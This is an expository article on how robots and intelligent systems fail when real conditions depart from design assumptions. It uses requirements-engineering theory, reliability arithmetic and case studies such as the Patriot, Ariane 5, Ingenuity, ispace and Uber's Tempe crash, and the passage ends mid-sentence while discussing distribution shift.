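# When robots and intelligent systems meet conditions they were not designed for

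## How can a machine fail when nothing in it is broken?

Engineers design robots and other intelligent systems for particular conditions, such as certain floors or roads, certain users, and a certain length of service. When the actual conditions differ, as they often do, a machine can follow its instructions exactly, with every part working, and still injure someone or leave its job undone. Both simple programmed devices and systems that learn from data fail this way. Engineers had terms for such failures long before robots shared corridors and streets with the public. The terms come mainly from research on dependable computing and from requirements engineering, the study of what a system is for and what its builders must therefore make it do.

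An invented example will serve. A delivery robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building at 2 metres per second, somewhat faster than most people walk. Its specification, the statement of what the machine itself must do, requires full braking as soon as a person is 0.6 metres ahead. From that moment the distance the robot needs to stop is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the wheels grip the floor. On a dry floor μ is 0.5 and the robot stops in about 0.41 metres, with 19 centimetres to spare. Then a cleaner mops the corridor. On the wet floor μ drops to 0.15 and the stopping distance grows to about 1.36 metres. The robot starts braking at the same 0.6 metres and is still doing about 1.5 metres per second when it hits the person.

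Nothing has broken. The sensor detected the person at the right distance, the software sent the braking command and the brakes held the wheels. A technician who tests the robot against its specification the next morning will pass it, and would pass it on the wet floor too, since the specification fixes where braking must begin and not where the robot must come to rest. (The formula is generous to the robot. It leaves out the delay before the brakes act, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the whole margin even on a dry floor.)

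### Failure, error and fault

If the robot did what its specification required, was the collision a failure of the robot? The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which grew out of work on terminology that began with a joint committee in 1980. It defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, and the system's environment as all those others: hardware, software, people and the physical world. For a system in use, it lists specific members of the environment, from users and maintenance staff to power supplies and intruders. The water is plainly part of the physical world, but the cleaner fits none of the human categories neatly, because cleaners don't use the robot, maintain it or supply it with anything.

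They define a system's function as what it is meant to do, and its functional specification as a description of that function. By their definition, a system fails when the service it delivers departs from correct service, which is service that implements the function. This can happen because the system violates its specification or because the specification doesn't adequately describe the function. The robot failed for the second reason. Its function was to deliver parcels without running into people, and the 0.6-metre rule adequately described that function only on dry floors.

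If failure were measured against the document instead of the function, the wet-floor collision would not count as a failure, and a maker could dismiss any complaint by pointing to the text. But measuring it against the function means that someone has to judge what the function was. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise some of them only from their consequences. Nobody will dispute that a collision is a failure, but the office manager and the safety officer might well disagree about a robot that brakes for everyone within three metres and takes an hour to cross the building.

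An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or a condition in the system's surroundings activates it. The robot fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because its erroneous state is physical. Every value in its memory is what the designers put there, but the robot is 0.6 metres from a person, moving at 2 metres per second, with too little grip to stop in time.

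The fault could be the water outside the robot or the assumption about grip behind the figure of 0.6 metres. Avižienis and colleagues would count both as faults. In their scheme, an external fault does harm only if the system already contains an internal fault, called a vulnerability, that lets it in. They also list "unwarranted assumptions" among the flaws that a specification can contain. On this reading, the choice of 0.6 metres was a dormant fault through months of dry floors, and the mop activated it. Researchers disagree about whether such an assumption is also a defect of the robot, in the sense that wrong code or a cracked wheel would be.

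### What the specification takes for granted

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a specification relates to the purpose it serves. Their account helps engineers locate the fault more exactly than calling a specification inadequate does. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) contrasts failures caused by programming errors, such as those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, with failures in which the hardware and software both behave correctly but the result is still wrong, perhaps disastrously. He attributes the second kind to errors about requirements, including faulty reasoning about the environment.

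Jackson starts from the idea that requirements are about the environment, not the machine. The customer wants nobody in the corridor to get hurt, a condition on people, floors and moving objects that can be stated without mentioning software. But the machine can directly detect and affect only what Jackson calls shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment, such as a sensor reading or a braking command. Everything the customer cares about lies outside these phenomena and is linked to them by a chain of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.

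A lift controller can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor, so it has to position the car indirectly. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is good enough. If the mechanism wears and the car coasts for 12 inches instead, the same controller, doing exactly the same thing, leaves passengers with a step of nearly 4 inches.

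Jackson and Zave express the relationship in one line of logic:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification and K is the domain knowledge, meaning the facts about the environment that the design relies on. (Jackson's paper uses E, for environment, in place of K.) The symbol ⊢ means that R must follow from K and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment. The word "knowledge" is somewhat too strong for K. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson, gives "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" as two names for the same thing. That seems right, because engineers can't tell whether a statement they believe is true just by reading it.

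For the robot the three terms are as follows.

- R: the robot does not run into a person standing in its path.
- S: when the sensor detects a person 0.6 metres ahead, the robot brakes fully.
- K: the floor grips the wheels well enough to stop the robot from 2 metres per second within 0.6 metres. Solving the stopping formula for μ turns this into a number: friction must be at least 0.34.

On a dry floor at 0.5, K is true and R follows, but on a wet floor at 0.15, K is false. S is still true, because the robot did brake at 0.6 metres, and the reasoning from K and S to R is still valid, since reasoning can be valid even when a premise is false. But with K false, the design no longer guarantees R, though the robot may still miss a person who jumps out of the way.

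A machine's specification typically omits some of the physical facts it depends on. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a visitor going in. A hydraulic damper guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and another 10 before the next push is possible. From this Jackson and Zave derive a rule that the machine must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last coin. A programmer needs only this rule, which doesn't mention the damper. If the damper leaks and a visitor gets through in 400 milliseconds, a machine that locks after 700 obeys its specification but can let the next visitor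 in free.

They also point out that the machine does better to wait than to lock at once, because another coin may arrive in the meantime and make the lock unnecessary. This is a good reason to use up most of the margin that the damper provides. Designers of the delivery robot would be similarly tempted to make it brake late, because a robot that brakes early in a busy corridor keeps stopping for people who were about to step aside.

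They could choose a different S. If braking began at 1.4 metres, or if the robot never exceeded 1.3 metres per second, R would follow for any floor with friction of 0.15 or more, though spilled cooking oil might lower the friction below that. Changing S changes which K the design needs, but every S needs some K. It may be impossible to write K down completely because, Jackson argues, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. K also has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in service, including changes the machine causes. For example, people who have watched the robot stop for them all month may start to walk closer in front of it. Looking back on the framework, Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

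Jackson's paper gives a real example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. The indicator depended on whether current was on in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not on the valve's position. According to Jackson, nobody had defined what "shut" referred to in the world. In terms of K, inferring the valve's position from the current relied on an assumption about the equipment that was false that day.

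A design's assumptions about its surroundings can be true in one building and false in another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door that unlocks when someone enters a valid password. The door is meant to admit only authorised people, and the design assumes that they will remember their passwords and keep them private. That may hold in an office, but the same system fails entirely in a care home where residents forget their passwords and so share them. Easterbrook adds that designers sometimes adopt an assumption they know will not hold everywhere because it simplifies the design, and this limits where the system should be used. Makers of automated vehicles record such limits as an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work.

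Easterbrook also sets out four questions that a quality check has to cover, and they show why ordinary testing would miss the wet floor. Does the program satisfy its specification? Does the specification satisfy the requirements, given the stated properties of the surroundings? Did the engineers find all the relevant requirements? Did they find all the relevant properties of the surroundings? The robot passes the first three but fails the fourth. The first is objective enough that a computer could in principle answer it, but the fourth depends on someone having considered that floors get mopped.

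### How often the surroundings differ

On a particular floor at a particular moment, K is either true or false. Over a year of service it will be true at some times and false at others, and the building's manager will want to know how often the robot will hit someone. Estimating this requires a description of how the robot is used that includes how often each condition occurs. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories called such a description an operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. A sample profile for a telephone service in slides by Musa (1999) assigns a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call, 0.17 to an unanswered one and 0.15 to a fax, and the remaining entries bring the total to 1.

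Musa and Ackerman have testers choose test cases in proportion to the profile, which also limits what the testers can conclude. For example, Musa and Ackerman think testing can support the claim, to a stated level of confidence, that a program has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in "a probabilistically defined environment". Their simplest model, in which the failure rate stays constant, applies only while both the software and the profile stay unchanged.

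Combining the profile with test results takes one sum. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, who assess groups of language models that extract hazard statements from chemical records, write it in this form:

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₖθₖ

Here each p is the share of occasions on which a condition occurs, each numbered θ is the probability of failure in that condition, and θ without a number is the overall probability of failure.

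For the robot, an occasion is any stop it makes for a person, and a failure is contact with that person. Suppose that contact follows 0.1% of stops on dry floors and 4% of stops on wet ones. Most stops on wet floors still end without contact because most people step aside and the robot is often moving slowly when it brakes. If 5% of stops happen on wet floors, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%. If half of them do, the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%.

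| Share of stops on wet floors | Overall failure rate | Failures in 10,000 stops | Chance of 100 stops without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.295% | 29.5 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.05% | 205 | 13% |

The failure rate rises about sevenfold between the second row and the third, although the robot, software and brakes are the same. Even in the second row, where only one stop in twenty is wet, wet stops account for 20 of the 29.5 failures. The last column treats stops as independent, which is not quite right, because wet stops will cluster on mornings when the cleaner has been round.

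A reliability figure therefore describes a machine used in a particular way. If a maker measures 0.295% in one office building, a hospital with a kitchen at the end of the corridor should not expect the same figure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that two users can run an identical program and face different probabilities of failure, because one often enters the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first set nine times in ten would get about 87% right answers, while a user with the reverse mix would get about 59%. These mixes are only illustrative, because nobody had measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

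For the same reason, a count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. The robot's assumption about grip could cause failures often or almost never. If the cleaners work only at night, when the robot is parked, it may almost never cause one.

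The sum is easy to calculate, but its inputs are harder to get. Engineers have to estimate the profile, for example, from whatever records exist. To account for this uncertainty, Tunctürk and colleagues give each share a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. For a robot with a log of 20 stops, one of them on a wet floor, their method puts the expected wet share between 4.5% and 13.6% and the overall failure rate between 0.28% and 0.63%, assuming a prior weight of 2, which the analyst has to choose. With 50 wet stops in a log of 1,000, the failure rate range narrows to between 0.295% and 0.302%. However long the log is, the estimate can still be wrong if conditions change, for example if a new cleaning contract changes how often the floor is wet.

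The failure rates for each condition can be missing too. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses the same sum and estimates the failure probability in a condition as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests in that condition. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few observations, gives this result when every test has passed. With 998 successful tests on dry floors and none on wet ones, the estimate is 0.1% for dry floors and one half for wet floors, which is the rule's result without any evidence. If 5% of stops are on wet floors, the overall estimate is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the untested condition.

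All of this assumes that "wet floor" is on the list of conditions. Musa and Ackerman's profile is a list of inputs to a program, and the robot has no sensor that would make the state of the floor an input. Zhao's definition is wider and includes the relevant operating conditions as well as the demands on the system. But a profile compiled from the robot's own records would contain routes, times, loads and distances to people, with stops on wet floors mixed in with stops on dry ones. Someone would have to ask the cleaners when they mop to separate the two.

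## How does a wrong assumption about the surroundings become a failure?

Nobody checked the delivery robot's assumption about grip against the floors it would drive on, because nobody asked the cleaners when they mop. Accident investigators have traced, step by step, how similar oversights led to failures in real machines. Conditions can differ from what a design assumes in at least five ways: the machine runs for longer than planned, a quantity leaves its assumed range, a sensor lacks something it relies on, the mission changes after engineers have settled the design, or people do things the designers didn't model. One well-documented case illustrates each. The kinds overlap, and the cases can't show how common each kind is because famous accidents are not a random sample.

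### Longer use than planned: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. According to the US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Army originally planned to use the Patriot in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 2,400 km/h. Each battery would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about 6,000 km/h. By the time of the attack, the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours.

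After the radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the Patriot's computer calculates where the object should appear next and processes only the part of the radar beam that covers this area, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud. The calculation uses the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate away from the missile.

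The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. GAO gives the accumulated error but not its size per tick. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked that out. The software multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Cut off after 23 binary places, 0.1 becomes

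0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

This is too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error grows to

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

which is GAO's figure exactly.

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
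| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 6,000 km/h that GAO gives elsewhere, the last shift would be closer to 575 metres. Either shift is far too large, because the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half, which happens after about 20 hours.

Skeel noticed that this can't be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the system has been running. If the software converts both times in the same way, both are short by the same tiny proportion and nearly all of the error cancels. Over a ten-second interval, the remaining error would move the gate by less than two centimetres. Skeel inquired further and found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine while adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles. The program needed the routine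 in about half a dozen places, but the programmers missed some of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result included the full drift since start-up. Skeel doesn't name a source for the missed calls, but the argument that a uniform error would cancel is sound, and GAO's account doesn't otherwise explain why the error didn't cancel.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but they did not. They believed the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times"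 could shift the gate, but did not say how long. A crew that knew the limit could have stayed within it by switching the battery off and on again, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems that appear only in long runs.

A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

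### A quantity outside its assumed range: Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to equipment that had worked well on Ariane 4. Both rockets used an inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving, and sends the results to the main computer. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

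Part of that software aligns the unit before launch and produces nothing meaningful after lift-off, but engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let launch teams restart quickly if someone halted the countdown in its last few seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the rocket would share software with its predecessor. The board presumes they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

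The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on that speed, and the value grew much larger than anyone had expected.
2. The software tried to store the value as a 16-bit signed integer, a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The conversion failed, and no code was in place to handle the error.
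3. The standby unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters from the main stage, and this set off the self-destruct system.

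The engineers left the gap in step 2 deliberately. They had found seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way, and they protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, K included the assumption that horizontal bias stays within 16 bits for the first 40 seconds of flight. This was true for Ariane 4's trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this assumption against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

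The shutdown rule also depended on an assumption, because Ariane's engineers had planned for random hardware failures. A standby unit protects well against those, since two parts rarely break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against an error in software that both units run. In the board's words, the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

A ground test could have exposed the problem by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory while a turntable rotated it. The supplier had no reason to run this test because the specification did not include the trajectory. The project had originally planned to connect the real units to its simulations of the whole flight, but it dropped that plan in 1992 and used software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, the board reproduced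 the failure in simulations with the real software and the actual trajectory.

Among its 14 recommendations, the board asked the project to switch off the alignment function at lift-off, include trajectory data in specifications and tests, and keep every sensor sending its best estimate. It also asked for a review of all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values the equipment supplies.

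The delivery robot's wet floor is the same kind of mismatch, because mopping lowers friction below the range the braking rule assumes.

### A missing feature that the sensor needs: Ingenuity

The Patriot and Ariane 5 failed because of how their software processed a number. The small helicopter Ingenuity crashed on Mars because it had too little to measure. Its engineers had planned up to five test flights over 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years, with its last flight on 18 January 2024.

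The helicopter Ingenuity estimated its speed by following features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter's designers had expected flat terrain with plenty of texture, such as pebbles. By its 72nd flight, Ingenuity had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few features to follow.

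The flight was a short vertical hop in which Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to reliably estimate sideways speed, which the helicopter needed to land within its design limits. It came down moving fast sideways and hit the slope of a ripple, which made it pitch and roll. This sudden movement bent the spinning rotor blades under loads greater than they were designed for, and all four snapped about a third of the way in from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that it tore off the rest of one blade, and the excessive demand for power cut communications. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told CBS News, in *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*, that the slope was probably the steepest the helicopter had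 ever landed on and that the blades never touched the ground.

Investigators consider this scenario the most likely, but it has not been established. Ingenuity carried no flight recorder and sent back little data. At a briefing reported by SpaceNews, Grip said that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous flight might have caused the blades to break just before the landing. The evidence for the navigation problem is firmer because the flight data show the system running out of features to track.

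Ingenuity's navigation system had already begun to struggle on flight 70, though still within the range of earlier experience. On flight 71 the problem forced an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit, but the helicopter appeared undamaged. The controllers sent it up again on flight 72 over the same kind of ground, partly to find out where it had landed. They had few other options because nobody could retrieve it.

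The investigation came too late to change anything on Ingenuity. Its engineers recommended that later Mars helicopters be able to navigate over featureless ground and handle their data more robustly when something goes wrong.

### A mission changed after the design was fixed: ispace's first lander

On 26 April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second and held itself upright, ready to touch down, while it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface.

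As ispace (2023) explains, the lander combined an estimate of its own altitude with measurements from a sensor. On the way to the landing site, it passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder and confirms that its reading was correct. But the gap between the reading and the estimate was larger than the software allowed for, so the software classed the sensor as faulty and ignored its measurements from then on. Using only the estimate, the lander calculated that its altitude was zero while it was still high above the crater floor. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and, ispace believes, fell the rest of the way.

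The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor malfunctioned. Like Ariane's shutdown rule, it treated a surprising value as a sign of broken equipment, but in both cases the equipment was working. Setting a limit on acceptable readings also means assuming that the ground never rises or falls by more than that limit between readings.

ispace names a change of landing site as a major contributing factor. The company had completed its critical design review, the checkpoint at which engineers settle a detailed design, in February 2021 and moved the site afterwards. It ran numerous landing simulations before the flight, but these did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Nothing about the lander had to change for the assumption to become false. Someone chose another place on a map, and the testing did not fully follow.

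The company promised to change the software and run a wider range of simulations. In June 2025, a second lander using the new software also crashed, but according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025), company officials said that the software fixes had worked and that hardware caused this crash.

### People acting otherwise than modelled: the Uber crash in Tempe

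At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

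The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software predicted each object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on the object's type. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

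The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's type. It kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
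| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road, but none of these predictions had her crossing it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer avoid her this way, and a collision was imminent. The car was then roughly 22 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h. The software limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop even if the brakes had reached that limit at once.

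The software did not brake. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the system to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

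The missing goal alone was not enough to cause the crash. NTSB notes that the software might have predicted the crossing from the pedestrian's observed movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The assumption about crosswalks contributed to the crash together with unstable classification, a rule that erased her track and a delay before braking.

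The NTSB named the employee as the probable cause. The employee had been looking down at a phone, despite having a clear line of sight to the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds. An attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. So the design also assumed that someone with little to do for long periods would keep watching the road. The NTSB calls the loss of attention in such work automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk or guarded against it. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

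The woman was crossing illegally, and the NTSB found that drugs had possibly impaired her judgment, but Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare employees for them, and employees told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even so, the goals its software could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing between junctions.

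When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the car would brake hard even if that could only soften a collision. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, two employees rode in each car, and Uber kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a scenario it already knew, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

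### Would the machines have failed in their intended use?

Most of these cases also contain an ordinary mistake, such as a missed call to a software routine or a poorly supervised employee. It would be easy to relabel every software bug as an unexpected environment, or the other way round. One way to check is to imagine the machine in its intended use with all its flaws still in place. If it would still have failed, the change of conditions does not explain the failure.

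The Patriot passes this check fairly clearly. After four hours the clock error is 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at the top of the intended speed range covers about 9 metres in that time. According to GAO, the system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 137 metres, though the comparison is rough because the gate for an aircraft may differ in size. If Skeel is right, the failure required both the coding mistake and the long run. The battery could have run for 100 hours with almost no error if the routine had been used in every place, and the mistake would have been harmless if the battery had run for only a few hours. The mistake came from adapting the system to its new targets.

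Ingenuity is the clearest case. It completed its five planned flights and dozens more over ground that suited its camera. Its navigation method, which had a known limit, failed after years of unplanned use. The investigators report no coding error.

Whether Ariane 5 met conditions it was not designed for depends on whether the machine in question is the rocket or its inertial unit. The rocket was being used exactly as intended, in acceptable weather, with its engines performing normally, on the kind of trajectory its designers had planned. The inertial unit had flown on Ariane 4 without any such failure, and could not have failed this way on that rocket's trajectory. The rocket was part of the unit's environment, so an engineer responsible for the unit, unlike one responsible for the rocket, can reasonably say that it met conditions outside its design. The board was investigating the rocket,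 and it attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software".

The first ispace lander raises a similar difficulty because ispace changed the landing site after the design review, and landing at the new site then became the intended use. ispace blames this change for the failure, so the lander would probably have fared better on the route its engineers originally had in mind. This is an inference, because the company's account includes no simulation of that route.

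In the Tempe crash, the road conditions were within the car's intended use. Uber allowed testing at up to 72 km/h, at night, on mapped city streets in dry weather, and the car was within all of these limits. Pedestrians who cross between junctions are an ordinary part of such streets. The software's assumption about them was false from the first day of testing, so it makes little sense to say that conditions changed. Uber's procedures required an attentive employee in the car, and the employee's inattention was the only departure from the intended use. A company that uses such inattention to excuse the software has to show that people can do the job as designed, and the NTSB's findings on complacency suggest that many can't do it for long.

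By contrast, the second ispace lander's laser rangefinder was late in delivering valid measurements on 6 June 2025, and the lander could not slow down enough. ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software, the propulsion and the power supply, and found no sign that the sensor was wrongly mounted or the lander was tilted. The remaining explanations were that the rangefinder had deteriorated in flight or had performed worse than expected from the start. The company's technology chief said, in remarks reported by jatan.space, that it was a different model from the one on the first lander because the supplier had discontinued the earlier model.

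If the rangefinder deteriorated, the hardware failed in its intended use, and no change in the surroundings is needed to explain the failure. If it instead performed worse than expected, the failure is harder to classify. A sensor can meet its manufacturer's specification and still fall short over a particular surface or at a particular speed, in which case the expectation was partly wrong. ispace's published analysis does not distinguish between the two possibilities.

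An external task force then reviewed the accident, and ispace summarized its conclusions in *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026). The task force looked beyond the rangefinder to the people and decisions around it. Its seven recommendations include a better process for choosing suppliers, more resources for testing, improved handling of faults on board, and navigation that uses the terrain below. The review was not fully independent, because ispace commissioned it and several ispace executives served on the task force alongside specialists from the Japanese, US and European space agencies. Still, the recommendations on suppliers and testing address how a weak sensor came to be used on the mission, which replacing the sensor would not.

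The check depends on how the intended use is described. The wet-floor collision happened outside the intended use if the delivery robot's maker specified "dry corridors", but inside it if the maker specified "office corridors", because offices mop their floors. A maker who writes the description after an accident can get either answer. The Ariane board found that the inertial unit's specification did not state the operating restrictions that followed from its design. The board wanted to make such a statement mandatory for every mission-critical device, since anyone comparing the inertial unit's restrictions with the Ariane 5 trajectory could have seen the conflict before the launch.

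## Why do learned systems get worse when conditions change?

The Ariane board asked for a review of every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values its equipment supplied. This was a large but feasible job, because engineers had made the assumptions and reviewers could read the code that depended on them. Reviewers have much less to read when a system learns from examples.

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot drops the 0.6-metre braking rule and trains a neural network to decide when to brake. A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula's outputs roughly match the right answers in a set of examples. Here the examples are 10,000 stops in dry office corridors, each with the sensor readings and the moment the robot should have started to brake. The trained network will start braking at about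 the right distance for a dry floor. It depends on grip as much as the old rule did, but no engineer chose a figure for friction, and none appears in the code or in any document. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, most of K has become the single assumption that the robot's surroundings in service will resemble those in the training examples.

The standard test doesn't check this assumption. Engineers set aside a random sample of the examples, train the network on the rest, and count its errors on the sample. The result is a fair estimate of how the network would do on more stops from the same corridors, but not in a hospital. Engineers call it a distribution shift when the data a system meets in service differ from the data used to train or test it.

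### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for what the robot's sensors measure and y for the right answer. Statisticians distinguish shifts by which probabilities change.

In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the right answer for each input stays the same. In symbols, p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not. For example, one person in 200 in the office corridors might use a wheelchair, compared with one in ten at a hospital. The robot should brake for wheelchair users the same way in both places, but its 10,000 examples contain only about 50 wheelchairs, so it may not have learned to do this well. If it brakes too late for 2% of wheelchair users and 0.1% of everyone else, its overall failure rate is 0.11% in the office and 0.29% in the hospital.

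In a label shift, the categories change in frequency, while the members of each category look the same as before. Now p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. Suppose the robot also has to predict whether a person ahead will step aside or stay put, and its best clue is whether the person looks at it. Of those who step aside, 80% look first, and of those who stay put, 30% do. In the office 90% of people step aside, so someone who looks will step aside with probability

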